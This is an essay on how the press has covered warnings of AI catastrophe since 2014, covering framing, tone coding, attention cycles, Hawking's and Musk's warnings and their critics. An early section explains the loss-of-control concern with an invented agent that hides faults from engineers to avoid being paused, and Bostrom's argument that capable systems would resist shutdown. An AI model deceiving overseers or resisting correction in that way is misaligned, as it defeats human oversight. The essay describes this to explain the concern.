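# Ridicule and alarm in news coverage of AI catastrophe since 2014

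## The claim about AI catastrophe and the ways its press coverage is studied

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills or permanently disempowers most or all of humanity. "Existential risk" from AI is the chance of such an outcome. Journalists have reported warnings about it many times since 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking said that AI could end the human race, and were still doing so in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Some of this coverage is alarm, which presents the catastrophe as a real and pressing danger. Some is ridicule, which presents the worry as silly through a joke, an ironic aside, a film reference or a mocking label. Much of it is neither.

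News stories about AI catastrophe often feature a famous messenger (the person through whom a warning reaches the public) or a picture from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer called Skynet turns on humanity. It is easier to assert that these features made the worry look more or less credible than to measure their effect. To measure it, a researcher has to understand what the worry is and sort news stories by a method that other people could repeat.

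### The technical safety concern

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through a training process that rewards some outputs over others, rather than writing it line by line. The resulting system may have picked up a goal that is close to the one they wanted but not the same. In a weak system the difference is a nuisance. The technical safety concern is that a very capable system may pursue the unintended goal and resist correction, since it will not reach that goal if people switch it off or retrain it. In an invented example, a company gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) the job of keeping deliveries on time, and engineers pause the agent whenever its records show a fault. An agent that plans well enough could work out that hiding faults keeps the deliveries moving, without being told to deceive anyone or feeling anything about the engineers. The worry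 about catastrophe extends this to systems that can out-plan the people overseeing them and that control things people depend on.

Researchers usually discuss the problem as "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. These scenarios vary in severity, so not every loss of control is an AI catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases where a system actively undermines human control and cases where people passively cede it.

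According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, expert opinion on how likely any of this is "varies greatly", though models have become better at planning and at undermining oversight since January 2025. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, rates the scenarios as weakly plausible and considers that enough reason to keep monitoring. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI existential risk, found through a database search in September 2024, and judged many of the claims bold and unsubstantiated. They also found that human-like portrayals of AI prevailed. Some of the papers tie the danger to the moment when a machine becomes conscious, and one expects AI to develop motivations once it is aware of its own mortality. The criticism of human-like portrayals applies strongly to those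 papers but not to the argument about unintended goals, which doesn't require AI to be conscious. Their criticism of speculative growth models and probabilities does apply to that argument, because the argument depends on how capable systems become.

A *Terminator* picture conveys one part of the claim, that a machine might not obey. It adds a metal body, a weapon and a grudge, and leaves out the training process that would explain where a wrong goal comes from. A reader who relies on the picture may see no armed robots around and reasonably conclude that there is nothing to discuss. Jokes tend to leave out the condition that the concern depends on, which is that AI systems become far more capable than their overseers, so a quip about a present-day vacuum cleaner answers a claim that safety researchers did not make.

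### Frame, tone and content analysis

A writer frames a subject by picking out certain parts of it and making them "more salient", which favours one view of the problem, its cause and its remedy. Communication researchers quote this definition, by the political scientist Robert Entman, more than any other, and the dissertation *From the Population Bomb to the Birth Dearth* reproduces it. Researchers who study science news describe a Pandora's box frame, in which a technology runs out of control, and its opposite, the social progress frame.

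Writers on opposite sides of a debate can use the same frame. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, give the example of the ethics frame in stories about genetically modified crops. Opponents used it to accuse scientists of "playing God", while supporters could use it to argue for a moral duty to end hunger. Tone, the attitude a writer takes towards the claim, is also separate from the frame. One journalist can use the Pandora's box frame for AI seriously and another as a joke, and a study that counts only frames will put both stories in the same category.

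Content analysis is the systematic coding of a defined sample of texts, by people or by software, so that researchers can count frames and tones. They choose the sample, write a codebook with a rule for each category, train the coders, check that the coders agree, and then code the rest. A simple codebook for tone might have four categories, shown here with an invented headline for each:

- Alarm: "We have only years left to stop AI from wiping us out"
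- Ridicule: "Professor begs world to prepare for toaster uprising"
- Neutral report: "Scientists sign statement on extinction risk from AI"
- Rebuttal: "AI takeover forecasts assume growth that chips cannot deliver"

Ridicule is fairly easy to tell from rebuttal, because a rebuttal includes a reason. Alarm is much harder to tell from neutral reporting. In the headline "AI could end humanity, professor warns", the alarm is the professor's, and the newspaper only reports it. If coders count that headline as alarm, the press will seem to grow more alarmed whenever a famous person gives a warning, even if no editor has changed their mind. The codebook therefore has to specify whose voice counts. It also has to specify the unit of analysis, since a sober article can appear under a joking headline and a picture of a robot skull, and the three may deserve different codes.

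Nisbet and Huge carefully measured how newspapers framed plant biotechnology. They searched a news database for articles on the subject in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1978 to 2004, removed duplicates and irrelevant items, and kept 767 news and opinion pieces. For each of nine frames, they scored an article 0 if the frame was absent, 1 if it was present and 2 if it led the story. A frame's prominence is its average score. If six articles out of ten lack a frame, three contain it and one leads with it, its prominence is 0.5. None of the nine frames covered ridicule, and they counted the label "Frankenfood", which alludes to Frankenstein's monster much as AI stories allude to Skynet, under the ethics frame. A study using this scheme for AI coverage would have to add a code for tone.

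Agreement between coders is easy to overstate when a category is rare. Suppose two people each read the same 100 headlines and mark the ones that contain ridicule.

| | Coder B: ridicule | Coder B: no ridicule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: ridicule | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Coder A: no ridicule | 5 | 78 | 83 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

They agree on 90 headlines out of 100, which sounds excellent. But most headlines contain no ridicule, so two people who marked headlines at random, at the same rates, would agree most of the time too. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that subtracts this chance agreement:

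κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder marks ridicule 17% of the time, so by chance both would mark it in 0.17 × 0.17 of cases and neither would in 0.83 × 0.83, for a total of about 0.718. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each coder had marked ridicule in half the headlines, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. If coder B had marked no ridicule, the two would still have agreed on 83 headlines, but kappa would have been zero.

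At least one coder saw ridicule in 22 headlines, but both saw it in only 12 of those. A fall in ridicule from 17 headlines in a hundred one year to 12 the next could therefore easily come from inconsistent coding. Nisbet and Huge used a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and reached 0.80 or higher for every variable on a 20% sample of their articles. The invented coders would also score about 0.65 on alpha. But Nisbet and Huge designed the categories and then did the coding themselves, which makes agreement easier to reach than it would be for two outsiders working from the codebook.

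Even when every story is coded correctly, a researcher still has to choose a denominator. Suppose a researcher finds 20 stories mocking fears of AI catastrophe among 500 stories about AI in one year, and 100 among 10,000 in a later year. The count has risen fivefold while the share has dropped from 4% to 1%. Someone who collects examples might conclude that mockery exploded, although a regular reader of AI news would come across it less often. A narrower denominator is the number of stories that mention AI catastrophe at all. If 40 stories did so in the earlier year and 400 in the later one, mockery fell from half of that coverage to a quarter. This narrower share is usually better for studying how the press treats the technical safety concern, but it takes the most work because the researcher must first find the stories that mention catastrophe.

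### Downs's cycle of attention

To interpret counts of news coverage over time, researchers need some idea of how press attention normally changes. The best-known account is from the American economist Anthony Downs, who argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public perception of most crises follows a cycle of rising interest and then boredom more than it follows real conditions. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

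In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, often set off by a dramatic event, when the public is frightened but confident that society can fix the problem quickly. People then realise how much money significant progress would take, and that it would also require sacrifices by large groups who benefit from things as they are. Intense interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some suppress thoughts of the problem and some get bored, usually while another issue is entering its own stage of discovery. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest". Downs thought it would still keep a higher average level of attention than problems the public has yet to discover,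 and that the agencies and programmes set up during the excitement would tend to survive.

Downs added that not every problem goes through the cycle, and that those that do generally have three characteristics: most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. AI catastrophe fits some of these conditions better than others.

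Downs was thinking of problems such as poverty and poor public transport, which usually affected less than 15% of Americans, so the rest had no daily reminder of them. AI catastrophe would affect nearly everyone, but it lies in the future, so nobody has a daily reminder of it and Downs's mechanism applies even more strongly. His condition that a minority suffers is not met, however, so no such group keeps up the pressure. Reporters cannot yet cover the harm itself, so they cover substitutes such as a speech, a letter, a resignation or a strange chatbot transcript. Downs also thought conditions are usually far worse in the pre-problem stage than when the public takes notice, whereas a danger that grows with the capability of AI systems would be greater by the time the public noticed.

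Downs's condition about benefits fits AI well. AI companies profit from building more capable systems and their customers profit from using them, so both would lose something if development slowed. If Downs is right, the discussion should at some point turn from whether the danger is real to who would pay for avoiding it.

The condition about excitement fits AI catastrophe worst. Downs, quoted in Simonpoli's (2023) student guide to the cycle, held that a problem must stay "dramatic and exciting" to keep the public's interest, because much of the public consumes news as entertainment. Extinction by machine is a very dramatic subject. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma to threats, with Skynet as the main example. They argue that people will worry more about Skynet than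 about climate change, just as they care more about the Siberian tiger than about an endangered blind mole-rat. They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", and conclude that a charismatic threat can take worry away from a duller one.

They separate intrinsic causes of a change in worry, meaning fresh evidence about the threat, from extrinsic ones such as a hit film, and they conjecture that both kinds have been at work since ChatGPT arrived. The distinction is useful for judging news coverage, but they offer no poll or count to show how much of the rise in worry had extrinsic causes, and they decline to estimate how much worry the threat deserves. They also consider only the side of charisma that frightens people. A film villain can make a threat vivid or laughable, and the excitement may wear off if readers have seen the film often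 enough, a possibility Downs allowed for with his phrase "no longer has them".

### Plant biotechnology as a test

Nisbet and Huge applied Downs's idea to plant biotechnology, a new technology whose critics warned of harms that regulators mostly set aside. The two newspapers they studied first mentioned it in 1978 and did not mention it again until 1983. Coverage rose to 26 articles in 1986 and 31 in 1987, around the time the Reagan administration divided oversight among existing agencies, and then fell below 20 a year for most of the 1990s. It peaked in 2000, when StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Nisbet and Huge call this a classic Downsian pattern.

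Coverage was low even at its peak. In 2000 the two papers ran 155 articles on plant biotechnology, compared with 324 on the Human Genome Project and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody fight. Only eight of the plant biotechnology articles made the front page. Nisbet and Huge attribute this largely to framing. Technical accounts of regulation and markets dominated the coverage, business and science reporters wrote most of the news stories, and political and general reporters wrote only 12.1% of the articles even in the peak period of 2000 to 2002. Stem cell research, by contrast, drew nearly 500 articles in 2001. Political conflict was the leading frame in that coverage, with a prominence of 1.02, followed by policy background at 0.70 and ethics at 0.62. In plant biotechnology coverage, the conflict frame never rose above 0.63 and the ethics frame never rose above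 0.38.

Drama and volume of coverage were correlated in these two cases. It is hard to tell from counts alone which caused the other, because political reporters bring conflict into stories and conflict also attracts political reporters. For AI, the finding suggests that safety researchers who explain their concern in technical terms can expect modest coverage on the science and business pages, while the drama that would get them onto the front page is likely to bring the film pictures with it.

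Nisbet and Huge also list the standard complaints that Downs left the mechanism behind the cycle unstated, ignored how people define an issue, and overlooked competition from other issues. His own example, the environment, gives another reason for caution. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, in the magazine *Resources*, draws on Harris and Gallup polls from 1976 and 1977, several years after the environment had lost its prominent place in the media. Few people named it unprompted as the country's biggest problem, but pollsters who asked about it directly found strong and even increasing concern. Falling coverage is therefore poor evidence that readers have stopped caring about an issue. By the same reasoning, a burst of mocking coverage is weak evidence that readers have stopped believing the claim about AI catastrophe.

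### Four readings of the record since 2014

Coverage of AI catastrophe could follow a cycle of the kind Downs described, with quiet years in which only specialists worry, one great burst of alarm mixed with confidence that governments can act, stories about the costs of acting, and a long decline to a level somewhat above the starting point. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows sketched a version that also describes tone, in which reporters exaggerate something new, turn to a few doubters for the backlash, drop the topic and later start again. On her account, ridicule should follow alarm as a reaction to it. Downs's cycle is hard to refute because he let the stages vary in length and allowed interest to flare up again afterwards. It would count against the cycle if alarm kept returning at greater strength and coverage never turned to the costs of acting.

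A simpler possibility is that coverage spikes after an event and then fades without passing through stages. The Monkey Cage's *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who says that a dramatic event such as a shooting sets off a surge of news and that journalists then move on unless new events hold their attention. Hayes uses Downs's term for this pattern, though it involves much less than Downs's five stages. If this is right, each peak in AI coverage will have a dated trigger, coverage will then fall back to roughly its previous level, and the tone of one episode will be a poor guide to the tone of the next. Famous episodes are a biased sample for testing this, because they are chosen from the spikes. The quiet weeks between them matter as much, and studying those weeks requires published counts of AI coverage.

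Attention can also rise in steps. *A Linear Approach to Issue Attention* (2013), a post on a politics course blog, summarises work by the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone, who suggest that attention to some issues, such as tobacco, builds through a series of triggers towards extensive government action. If attention to AI catastrophe rises this way, each episode should start from a higher level of coverage than the last and meet less ridicule. Here, less ridicule means a smaller share of the stories about AI catastrophe, since ridicule's share of all AI news could fall simply because AI news has grown.

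Finally, alarm and ridicule may coexist, appearing in different outlets in the same week. Tone would then depend much more on the writer and the intended readers than on the year. Nisbet and Huge found a similar pattern for frames in two newspapers, where the ethics frame had a prominence of 0.15 in articles by science writers and 0.88 in guest opinion pieces. If AI coverage works the same way, a historian who reads only technology sites and another who reads only tabloids could disagree completely about the tone of coverage in the same month.

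## Warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates, 2014 to 2018

Before 2014, worry about AI catastrophe was in what Downs would have called the pre-problem stage. The cyberneticist Kevin Warwick had written a popular book about it, *March of the Machines*, in 1997, and a few philosophers and computer scientists discussed it among themselves, but the news seldom covered it. Between 2014 and 2018, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates made it a familiar news subject.

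### The warnings of 2014

The warnings began on 1 May 2014, when the *Independent* printed an article by Hawking and three other scientists. A chronology from the University of Nottingham connects the article to the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a dying scientist who lives on inside a computer. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". One co-author, Stuart Russell, is an AI researcher who co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In the same year, another co-author, the physicist Max Tegmark, helped found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large risks from technology.

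In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length account of the technical safety concern. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve its own design could far surpass people, perhaps quickly. He also argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal, even a trivial one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Gathering resources and staying switched on would help it reach almost any goal, so it would have reason to do both. Critics can dispute several steps of this argument, for instance by doubting that designers would give so much power to a system with so crude a goal.

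Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in early August 2014 and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October, he called AI probably "our biggest existential threat" and asked for some regulatory oversight. He also compared its developers to people in stories who summon a demon, sure that they can control it. Bostrom's argument does not depend on AI wanting to do harm, as a demon does.

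Hawking's best-known warning came on 2 December 2014, in an interview with Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, about a new Intel typing system that predicted the words Hawking wanted. The BBC's page for the full interview, *Stephen Hawking*, lists AI as the last of three subjects, after the typing system and an adult website. Asked about the technology, Hawking replied that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said such a system would redesign itself at an increasing rate, and people, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

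The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, is close to what he said. It keeps his "could" and attributes the warning to him, but omits that he meant "full" AI, not the primitive forms he had just called very useful. The article includes that distinction, his argument about self-redesign, and a reply from Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. The BBC introduced Carpenter as less gloomy. He did expect people to stay in charge for a decently long time, but he also said that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, sideline us or conceivably destroy us.

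Silicon Republic's *Stephen Hawking* (2014), from an Irish technology site, carried the argument about self-redesign in full, but other outlets changed more. City A.M.'s *Stephen Hawking*, from a London business paper, opened with a "robot revolution". As support, it cited a program that had passed a version of the Turing test by fooling 30 per cent of human judges, which has little to do with a system redesigning itself. Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* called him the world's most brilliant living scientist and likened the scenario to the *Terminator* films, a comparison that the BBC's written story does not contain. Hawking had talked about software, but these two papers evoked robots, as did many of the pictures that ran with such stories.

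The press was only partly to blame for the missing half of the argument. Hawking had explained why a machine might outrun people but not why it would then harm them, so even the BBC's careful article could not describe a machine doing harm by pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. At the Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015, he said that computers would overtake humans within a century and that people must make sure "the computers have goals aligned with ours". In October 2015 a teacher on Reddit complained to him about having the *Terminator* conversation with students over and over. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the matter and said the real risk with AI was competence, not malice. His answer summarized the technical safety concern well, but it came ten months after the headline that made him famous for the subject.

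### Gates and the open letters of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", with a list of research questions attached. The letter did not predict extinction. Its signatories included Hawking, Musk, Russell, Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the researchers behind modern neural networks. Days later *Popular Science* ran an article with a title styled as an open letter to people "tricked into fearing" AI. On the robotics site Robohub, Payne (2015), in *An open letter to everyone tricked into fearing AI*, picked out the article's best jibe, about who would protect mankind from its "willfully ignorant journalists". Unusually for jokes that year, it mocked reporters, but a reader who saw only that line would still have got the message that the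 fear was foolish.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, voiced concern about AI on 28 January in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being very intelligent, which he thought would be positive if people managed it well. A few decades later, he wrote, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He said that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. The BBC's headline was "Microsoft's Bill Gates insists AI is a threat". "Insists" and "threat" are both stronger than what he wrote, and the headline omits both the timescale and the benefits he expected first. *Brace yourself, humanity!* (Symons, 2015), published in the bioethics newsletter BioEdge, has a mock-heroic title, but the article is sober, quotes Gates correctly and notes that many technology leaders were sceptical. Under a codebook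 with separate codes for headline and body, its headline would count as ridicule and its body as neutral reporting.

In his comment, Gates endorsed someone else's technical argument and made none of his own, so the press had none to leave out. By December 2015, Silicon UK was wrongly attributing his remark to a BBC interview and giving the wrong year for Musk's speech at MIT.

A second open letter from the Future of Life Institute, on a different subject, followed in July 2015. More than 1,000 people, many of them AI and robotics researchers, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. They feared an arms race, and that people would use the weapons for assassinations and ethnic killings. The *Guardian*'s headline, "Musk, Wozniak and Hawking urge ban on warfare AI and autonomous weapons", described the demand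 correctly but named three famous people who do not research AI (Steve Wozniak co-founded Apple).

Six months later, Bolton (2016) wrote in the *Independent* article *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that the weapons letter had warned of the end of humanity if a superintelligence "turned" on its creators. The letter contains no such warning. The mistake matters because claims about weapons and claims about superintelligence call for different evidence, and readers who confuse them will look for signs of AI catastrophe in weapons development. An armed drone can kill people while doing exactly what its owner wants, whereas the technical safety concern is about systems that do not do what their makers intended.

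### The people who mocked the warnings

Andrew Ng was better qualified than most to mock warnings about AI. He had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google, and become chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 the news site Fusion published an interview with him, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Its writer contrasted Ng with Musk and Hawking, "people who are not intimately familiar with today's technologies", and imagined him facepalming at what they said. Ng himself was milder, saying he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might one day colonise the planet and suffer terribly there, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet.

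He saw no path from the software he and his colleagues wrote to software that turned evil, and most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentient machines. He argued that human-level AI would need quite different algorithms, because translation programs had read practically every parallel text in English and Chinese and still translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that. He thought an evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, and that the displacement of workers deserved more worry.

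The argument doesn't depend on AI becoming evil or sentient, but the objection about timing does address it. If a danger is centuries away and nobody knows what the machines will look like, early work may well be wasted. That objection depends on a forecast that has held up poorly, though. By 2026 governments were commissioning expert reviews that treat loss of control as a subject for current research. The comparison with Mars also assumes that the remedy takes less time to develop than the danger. Even in 2015, someone could have accepted Ng's view of the software and still wanted a few people to start early.

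At a conference in San Francisco in March 2016, Ng gave a shorter version of the joke, saying that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Fortune, 2016). He did not object to other people setting up committees to study the matter, but did not want to sit on one. The one-line version left out most of his argument, and Ng himself now used the phrase "killer robots", which had appeared in the headline of the earlier interview.

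The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for technology-friendly policy, mocked the warnings for a different reason. It gives an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the early nineteenth century, for what it considers the year's worst anti-technology ideas. When it announced the ten candidates in December 2015, ITIF (2015) listed first the "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, "even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". IBTimes UK also named Gates. The ban on killer robots was nominated separately, as were restrictions on automatic licence plate readers and the paper industry's opposition to electronic labels.

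The AI alarmists won with 27 per cent after a month of public voting. This was a clear lead among ten candidates, but ITIF (2016) gave no number of votes, and people who vote in a think tank's Luddite contest are hardly a representative sample of the public. Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, conceded that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites, but complained that they had spread a fear that would make policymakers and the public less willing to support AI research. He singled out Musk's phrase "summoning the demon", which he found especially strange from someone who was funding AI safety research. Atkinson argued that talking about the danger did harm, which would be a strong reason for silence only if the danger were small. He did not argue that the danger was unreal or explain how anyone would control a very capable system.

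The most public quarrel was between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, in July 2017. On 15 July Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and that government should regulate it before a disaster happened. He said people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. Eight days later, during a live broadcast from Zuckerberg's garden, a viewer asked him about Musk's view. Zuckerberg said that people who drummed up doomsday scenarios were negative and in some ways "pretty irresponsible", since AI would help to diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes. On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this, and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

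Newspapers could hardly resist two billionaires insulting each other, and the exchange contained little else to report. AI could bring the benefits Zuckerberg described and still pose the danger Musk warned about, and Musk's reply was about Zuckerberg. Musk had also described a killer robot to the governors himself. The press was therefore not always the source of the science fiction, and a historian who counts robots in AI coverage should check how many came from the people giving the warnings.

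### Galanos's study of the famous messengers

Vassilis Galanos, a scholar of science and technology then at Edinburgh, examined this period in *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), using ideas from expert studies, the part of sociology concerned with who counts as an expert and on what basis. Galanos studied press reports of public warnings that prestigious people made between 2014 and 2018, along with government policy documents from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Galanos put the warnings in date order, followed how they built up the view of AI as an existential threat, and then looked for traces of that view in the policy documents.

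Galanos calls the people who gave these warnings "expanding experts", meaning people with undeniable expertise in one field who extend their authority into another, where their knowledge is questionable. Hawking knew a great deal about black holes and Musk about running companies, but neither had worked as an AI researcher. The term describes a social process and doesn't imply that an expanding expert is wrong.

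Three of the policy documents appeared in October 2016, from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a policy department of the European Parliament and a committee of the US president's National Science and Technology Council. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which restates the study, describes how their aims differed. The Americans wanted researchers and private industry to work more closely together, the Europeans wanted early regulation, and the British wanted to coordinate regulation with industrial development. But all three called for close inspection of the ethical and legal implications of AI, including scenarios in which it gets out of control. Galanos found that the drafters had consulted few AI specialists, and that the documents showed the influence of prestigious commentators with little or no expertise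 in AI. Galanos therefore recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking, and that researchers study the links between the famous commentators and the new institutes for the study of future risks. The thesis notes that Bostrom was connected with four such institutes.

The claim about influence is the weakest part. Dates can show that a warning came before a document, and citations can show that the drafters had heard of it, but we still don't know what they would have written without it. Other scholars thought the three reports were probably independent responses to the revival of AI itself. Galanos suspected a hidden common cause but could not identify one.

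The documents also treated the warnings very differently. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the American committee considered the fear of superintelligent machines and concluded that it should have little impact on current policy. If Hawking and Musk influenced that report, their influence was to prompt a paragraph rejecting their view. The European case fits Galanos's account better. In May 2016, a draft report by the Parliament's legal affairs committee said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and might then challenge humanity's ability to control its own creation and ensure the survival of the species. But the draft began with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, so it had more than one source for the idea.

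Galanos's claim that AI specialists were absent from policymaking is better supported, though the thesis also suggests that some of this absence was voluntary. In interviews carried out between 2017 and 2019, 25 AI specialists in Britain complained that hype led people to expect or fear more than researchers could deliver, and many admitted that they had overpromised to win funding. They agreed that specialists had too little say in policy on their own work, but showed little desire to get involved. Later policy documents, such as those of the House of Lords committee on AI in 2018 and the European Commission's expert group in 2019, drew on more experts.

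Galanos is less convincing on the public debate, because some AI experts took part in it and were worried. Russell signed the *Independent* article in May 2014 and both open letters. In November 2014, about two weeks before Hawking's BBC interview, he wrote on the discussion site *Edge* that the main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. He then made much the same case as Bostrom about mismatched goals, so a technical argument from an AI researcher, only a few hundred words long, was already available when Hawking spoke.

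Other experts were just as firm on the opposite side. After Musk's speech to the governors, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, formerly of MIT, dismissed the call for regulation as nonsensical, arguing that nobody could foresee the threat it was meant to address. Ng agreed with Brooks, but Russell did not. If newspapers had quoted more AI experts, readers would have seen better arguments but no agreed answer.

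The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), written while the media were "buzzing" with Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, began its answer to whether people should worry with a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point this century, but found it very hard to say when. Galanos (2019), in *AI hype and experts*, a talk given at Edinburgh, called the expert data behind Bostrom's book suspicious. The complaint has some merit, because Bostrom carried out the survey himself with the philosopher Vincent Müller, and only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied. It is a reason not to treat the survey as the field's verdict, but not a reason to think that the other 71 would have answered like Ng.

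The simplest explanation for why reporters led with Hawking and not Russell is that they needed a name readers knew and an event that had just happened. Hawking had both on 2 December, with a new typing system, a famous synthetic voice and a quotable sentence. Russell's comment on *Edge* was part of an argument among intellectuals. Ng's interviewer and Atkinson, a critic, also picked out Musk and Hawking, who were easier to dismiss as outsiders than Russell, who co-wrote the textbook. This is an inference from a handful of stories, and the Reuters Institute's later study of British coverage is a better guide to how often such names appeared.

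### What a famous messenger does to credibility

Fame can help a warning reach more people and make them more likely to believe it. Press coverage is evidence only of reach, which even mockery can increase. Galanos's thesis cites consumer research by the marketing scholar Jonah Berger and colleagues, who suggested that bad publicity can raise sales of little-known products by making people aware of them. ITIF's award may have raised awareness of AI catastrophe in the same way, since it put the idea into several newspapers, but nobody measured what their readers thought before and after.

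Experiments on other subjects separate the two effects better. In a 1951 study, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave college students articles to read and varied only the named source. One article claimed that a practical atomic submarine could already be built. Some students read that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written it, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's position was 23 per cent with the trustworthy sources and 6.6 per cent with the untrustworthy ones. For the submarine article, the figures were 36 per cent and zero. On the future of cinemas, however, the trustworthy source, *Fortune* magazine, did slightly worse than a gossip columnist. After four weeks the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claim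 but no longer connected it with its source.

This suggests that Hawking's name could have made the warning more believable in December 2014, and that much of this effect could have faded by January. The analogy is limited because Oppenheimer was speaking about atomic energy, which he knew, and was compared with a propaganda paper. Newspaper readers in 2014 were choosing, if they were choosing at all, between a famous physicist and a computer scientist most of them had never heard of.

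*When Celebrities Speak* (2019), by the economist Vivi Alatas and colleagues, reports a much larger experiment on the effect of celebrity itself. Forty-six prominent Indonesian people and organisations, with 7.8 million Twitter followers between them, agreed to let the researchers send pro-vaccination messages from their accounts at random times. When a celebrity retweeted an ordinary person's message and a follower retweeted it again, the next reader saw the ordinary author but not the celebrity. Comparing these messages with ones the celebrity had written separated the effect of the name from the effect of a large audience. Users were far more likely to like or share a message when they could see that a celebrity had written it. Messages that cited a source spread less. The evidence that the campaign changed beliefs about vaccines was only suggestive.

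Those results closely fit the press coverage of Hawking and Musk, since the claim spread further with a celebrity's name attached and less far with references. But medical authorities agree on vaccination, and the celebrity only repeats their view. The experiment did not test how people judge a celebrity whom an expert like Ng contradicts.

In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether scientists lose credibility when they go beyond reporting findings. They showed 1,235 Americans a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, which reported a finding in some versions and urged action in others. The scientist's credibility suffered only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants. Readers may therefore tolerate a scientist's warning but object to a particular remedy. If so, Musk's call for regulation would be a greater risk to his credibility than his talk of extinction.

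The nearest thing to a test of how coverage of AI catastrophe affects opinion is a 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns to make such risks better known. Ten groups of 50 American and Dutch adults each read an article or watched a video about AI catastrophe. Before and after, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did. Participants also listed and ranked the events most likely to end humanity. After the article or video, AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list for 40 per cent of them on average, and for between 26 and 64 per cent in individual groups.

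The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from asking people the same question twice with an obvious hint in between. The second measure also counts everyone who moved AI up the list but no one who moved it down, so random changes in people's answers count as growing awareness. The study did not follow up to see how long the effect lasted.

The study provides even less evidence about the effect of the messenger. One of the successful items was a CNN clip featuring Hawking. On the forum where the study appeared, one reader attributed the clip's success to his reputation as a genius who, unlike Musk, was not politically divisive. Another replied that the clip's other speaker, the writer James Barrat, was a very smooth talker. Both could be right. If the true figure were 40 per cent, a group of 50 people would seldom produce a result as high as 64 per cent by chance, so the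 items probably did differ in their effect. But they also differed in speaker, length, medium and wording, and the results cannot show which of these mattered.

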